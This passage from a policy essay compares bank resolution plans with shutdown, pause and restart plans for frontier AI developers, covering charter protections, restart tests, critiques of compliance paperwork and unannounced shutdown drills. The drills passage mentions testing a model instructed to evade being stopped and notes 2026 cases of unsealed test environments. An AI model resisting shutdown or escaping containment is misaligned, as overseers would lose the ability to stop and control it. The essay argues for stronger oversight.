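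Such a lawsuit would be hard to win. Delaware law protects directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved the decision. But a suit can still take up time, and directors who expect one may hesitate.

A company can reduce the risk while it still has few owners by writing into its charter that directors may halt frontier work for safety reasons without weighing the effect on shareholders. It can then tell investors so in the prospectus. OpenAI has already done part of this. When Delaware's attorney general let it restructure in October 2025, the terms required directors to consider only the company's mission on safety and security questions, and let a safety committee halt a release. Those terms cover a pause better than a permanent shutdown, because dissolving a Delaware company normally takes the votes of a majority of its shares.

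Anthropic's balancing duty and the trust that will generally choose most of its directors are protections, but they are less strict than a clause that takes profit out of the decision. OpenAI may list in 2027, so it still has time to add more protections.

The main objection to such a clause is that it could protect bad managers, who might call a commercial failure a safety stop to avoid blame. Requiring an outside evaluator to confirm the danger within a month or two would make that harder.

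### Coming back

A bank's resolution plan barely covers restarting because the bank's critical services never stop. Finance does have a stop with a built-in restart, the trading halt. If the S&P 500 index of American shares falls 7% in a day, the exchanges usually halt trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes them until the next day. They used the 15-minute halt four times in March 2020. The halt works because the danger is panic, which may fade by itself. A timed restart would not suit a model that can break into power stations, because the model would be just as dangerous after the halt.

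Restarting AI work therefore has to depend on a repair. Guidelight gave OpenAI some credit for describing the steps it had to complete before resuming work, though the company had no formal public plan for future incidents. There was no agreed test for the return after Anthropic's June withdrawal, and the two sides spent two weeks arguing about one.

A usable restart rule would specify the defect that caused the stop, the evidence that would show it was gone, and a person outside the product team to judge that evidence. Access could return in stages, first to safety researchers, then to selected customers, and then to the public, much as happened with Fable and Mythos but with the order fixed beforehand.

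It is harder to decide what should happen if the deadline arrives and nobody is sure whether the model is safe. In American federal courts, an emergency order granted without hearing the other side lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it, which protects people if officials forget about them. But if a stop on a dangerous model expired automatically, a company could benefit from being slow with the evidence, and a thorough evaluation may take months, as METR's did at Anthropic. A better rule might require the authority to publish its decision and reasons by a fixed date and let the company appeal, with the stop continuing in the meantime. For a voluntary pause, it would be enough for the company to set a public end date and extend it only with an explanation.

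### How bank plans became paperwork

On 16 January 2026, Gould told banking lawyers that resolution planning had become an industry, which he had been part of, with whole divisions at banks and regulators, plus consultants and lawyers, whose jobs depend on it. In his experience, a living will is produced by "an extensive compliance exercise" and is little use as a reference for people dealing with a failing firm. Teams spend months or years on the narratives and appendices.

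His best evidence is that neither Silicon Valley Bank nor Credit Suisse followed its plan. He doubts that anyone had planned for what happened at Silicon Valley Bank, where the FDIC set up a special deposit insurance bank on Friday and the government invoked an emergency exception that Sunday. Switzerland's finance minister at the time said that winding up a global bank under its plan was legally possible but would do considerable economic damage.

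The regulators' reviews were also erratic. The first big banks filed in 2012, and the agencies added requirements before the next round. In August 2014 they gave feedback on that round and told the banks to skip that year's filing. The banks filed again in July 2015. In April 2016 the agencies rejected five of the eight largest banks' plans. Gould says they based the rejections on expectations they had never published. He now suggests that banks refile only every five to ten years, and his agency has proposed abolishing its rules on recovery plans.

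Parts of Gould's case are weaker. He cites law professor Michael Ohlrogge's estimate that failures have cost the FDIC at least $45 billion extra over fifteen years, and worries that planning contributed. But Ohlrogge dates the rise in costs from the start of the financial crisis, before banks had filed any plans. Gould also relies on the FDIC's inspector general, who found in December 2024 that the agency was not ready to resolve large regional banks. The inspector general also called for better plans, and partly blamed their faults on a moratorium from 2018 to 2021 and too few staff to review them. Banks' plans may therefore have failed in 2023 partly because the FDIC had neglected them.

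In the Bank of England's defence, published a week before the speech, Smith uses the same phrase to argue the opposite, that the British framework treats readiness as an ongoing obligation "rather than a compliance exercise". Banks run fire drills, and the authorities rehearse with each other and with their American and European counterparts. She credits this practice for the handling of the 2023 failures.

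Gould and Smith disagree less than they seem to. The British arm did not go through the insolvency that the Bank of England had announced on the Friday either. Gould concludes from such cases that the documents are of little use, while Smith concludes that practice helps a lot. They could both be right. Smith can't show what would have happened without the drills, and it helped that HSBC wanted to buy. But Gould also wants more preparation of a different kind, with the FDIC building up its own ability to sell a failed bank quickly.

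### Keeping AI plans usable

The lesson for AI is to examine what a developer can do and keep the documents short. California's panel wants developers to demonstrate a shutdown, which is harder to fake than a written description of one. An inspector could arrive unannounced, choose an agent or a model in a copy of the live system, and time how long it takes to stop. Anthropic needed a little over four and a half hours in June, which could serve as a first benchmark. The inspector could also count how many sessions were still running and how many customers had reached their fallback.

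Some drills should use a model instructed to avoid being stopped, since a switch that works only on a cooperative system is a weak safeguard. These drills have to run in a sealed environment, and there were several cases in 2026 of environments that were not sealed.

Officials need practice too. Smith thinks that weighing options as new facts arrive is especially suitable for rehearsal. The agencies that disagreed with Anthropic in June about its repair could have benefited from such rehearsal.

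Gould's speech also bears on who should write the plan. He accepts that a bank's parent company should plan its own bankruptcy, because its managers would still be there to carry it out. He objects to banks writing plans for the FDIC, which does the work itself when it takes over. A developer's managers stay in charge during a pause, so the developer should plan for one. A state that wants the power to shut down a company against its will should prepare that operation itself.

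A plan needs a reviewer who can reject it under standards published in advance. Those standards could build on *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria, some adapted from other high-risk industries. Using that many criteria could create too much paperwork, so a regulator might do better to pick ten that a drill can check.

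Rejecting a plan also needs to carry a penalty that regulators are willing to use. They can ultimately order a bank to break itself up, but that is so drastic that they hesitate. Blocking a developer's next release until its plan passes is a smaller penalty and would take effect immediately. It would have to apply to every frontier developer, or companies under the strictest regulator would fall behind.

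The reviewers must also be independent of the companies. Rif Saurous of METR told California's senate in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the companies keep working with them. The panel suggests that the state could assign auditors and withdraw their licences, which would help reduce this pressure.

The bank model fits worst on timing. The agencies took nine months to reject the 2015 plans. In 2026 Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 in about seven months, so a nine-month review would judge plans for models that customers had already stopped using. Gould's interval of five to ten years would be far too long here. A short plan, updated for each new frontier model before the company starts using it internally, would stay current without a yearly filing.

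A developer could publish more of its plan than a bank does, since it has no depositors who might panic. It could disclose the triggers, the people who decide and the restart test, while sharing security details only with the regulator. Lily Li, a lawyer quoted by Inc. Russia, warns that a company that makes very specific public promises about containment and breaks them may face lawsuits for misleading advertising. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, which makes them useless to everyone else. A law could remove that excuse by making the summary compulsory and protecting companies that depart from it in good faith, provided they promptly report and explain the departure.
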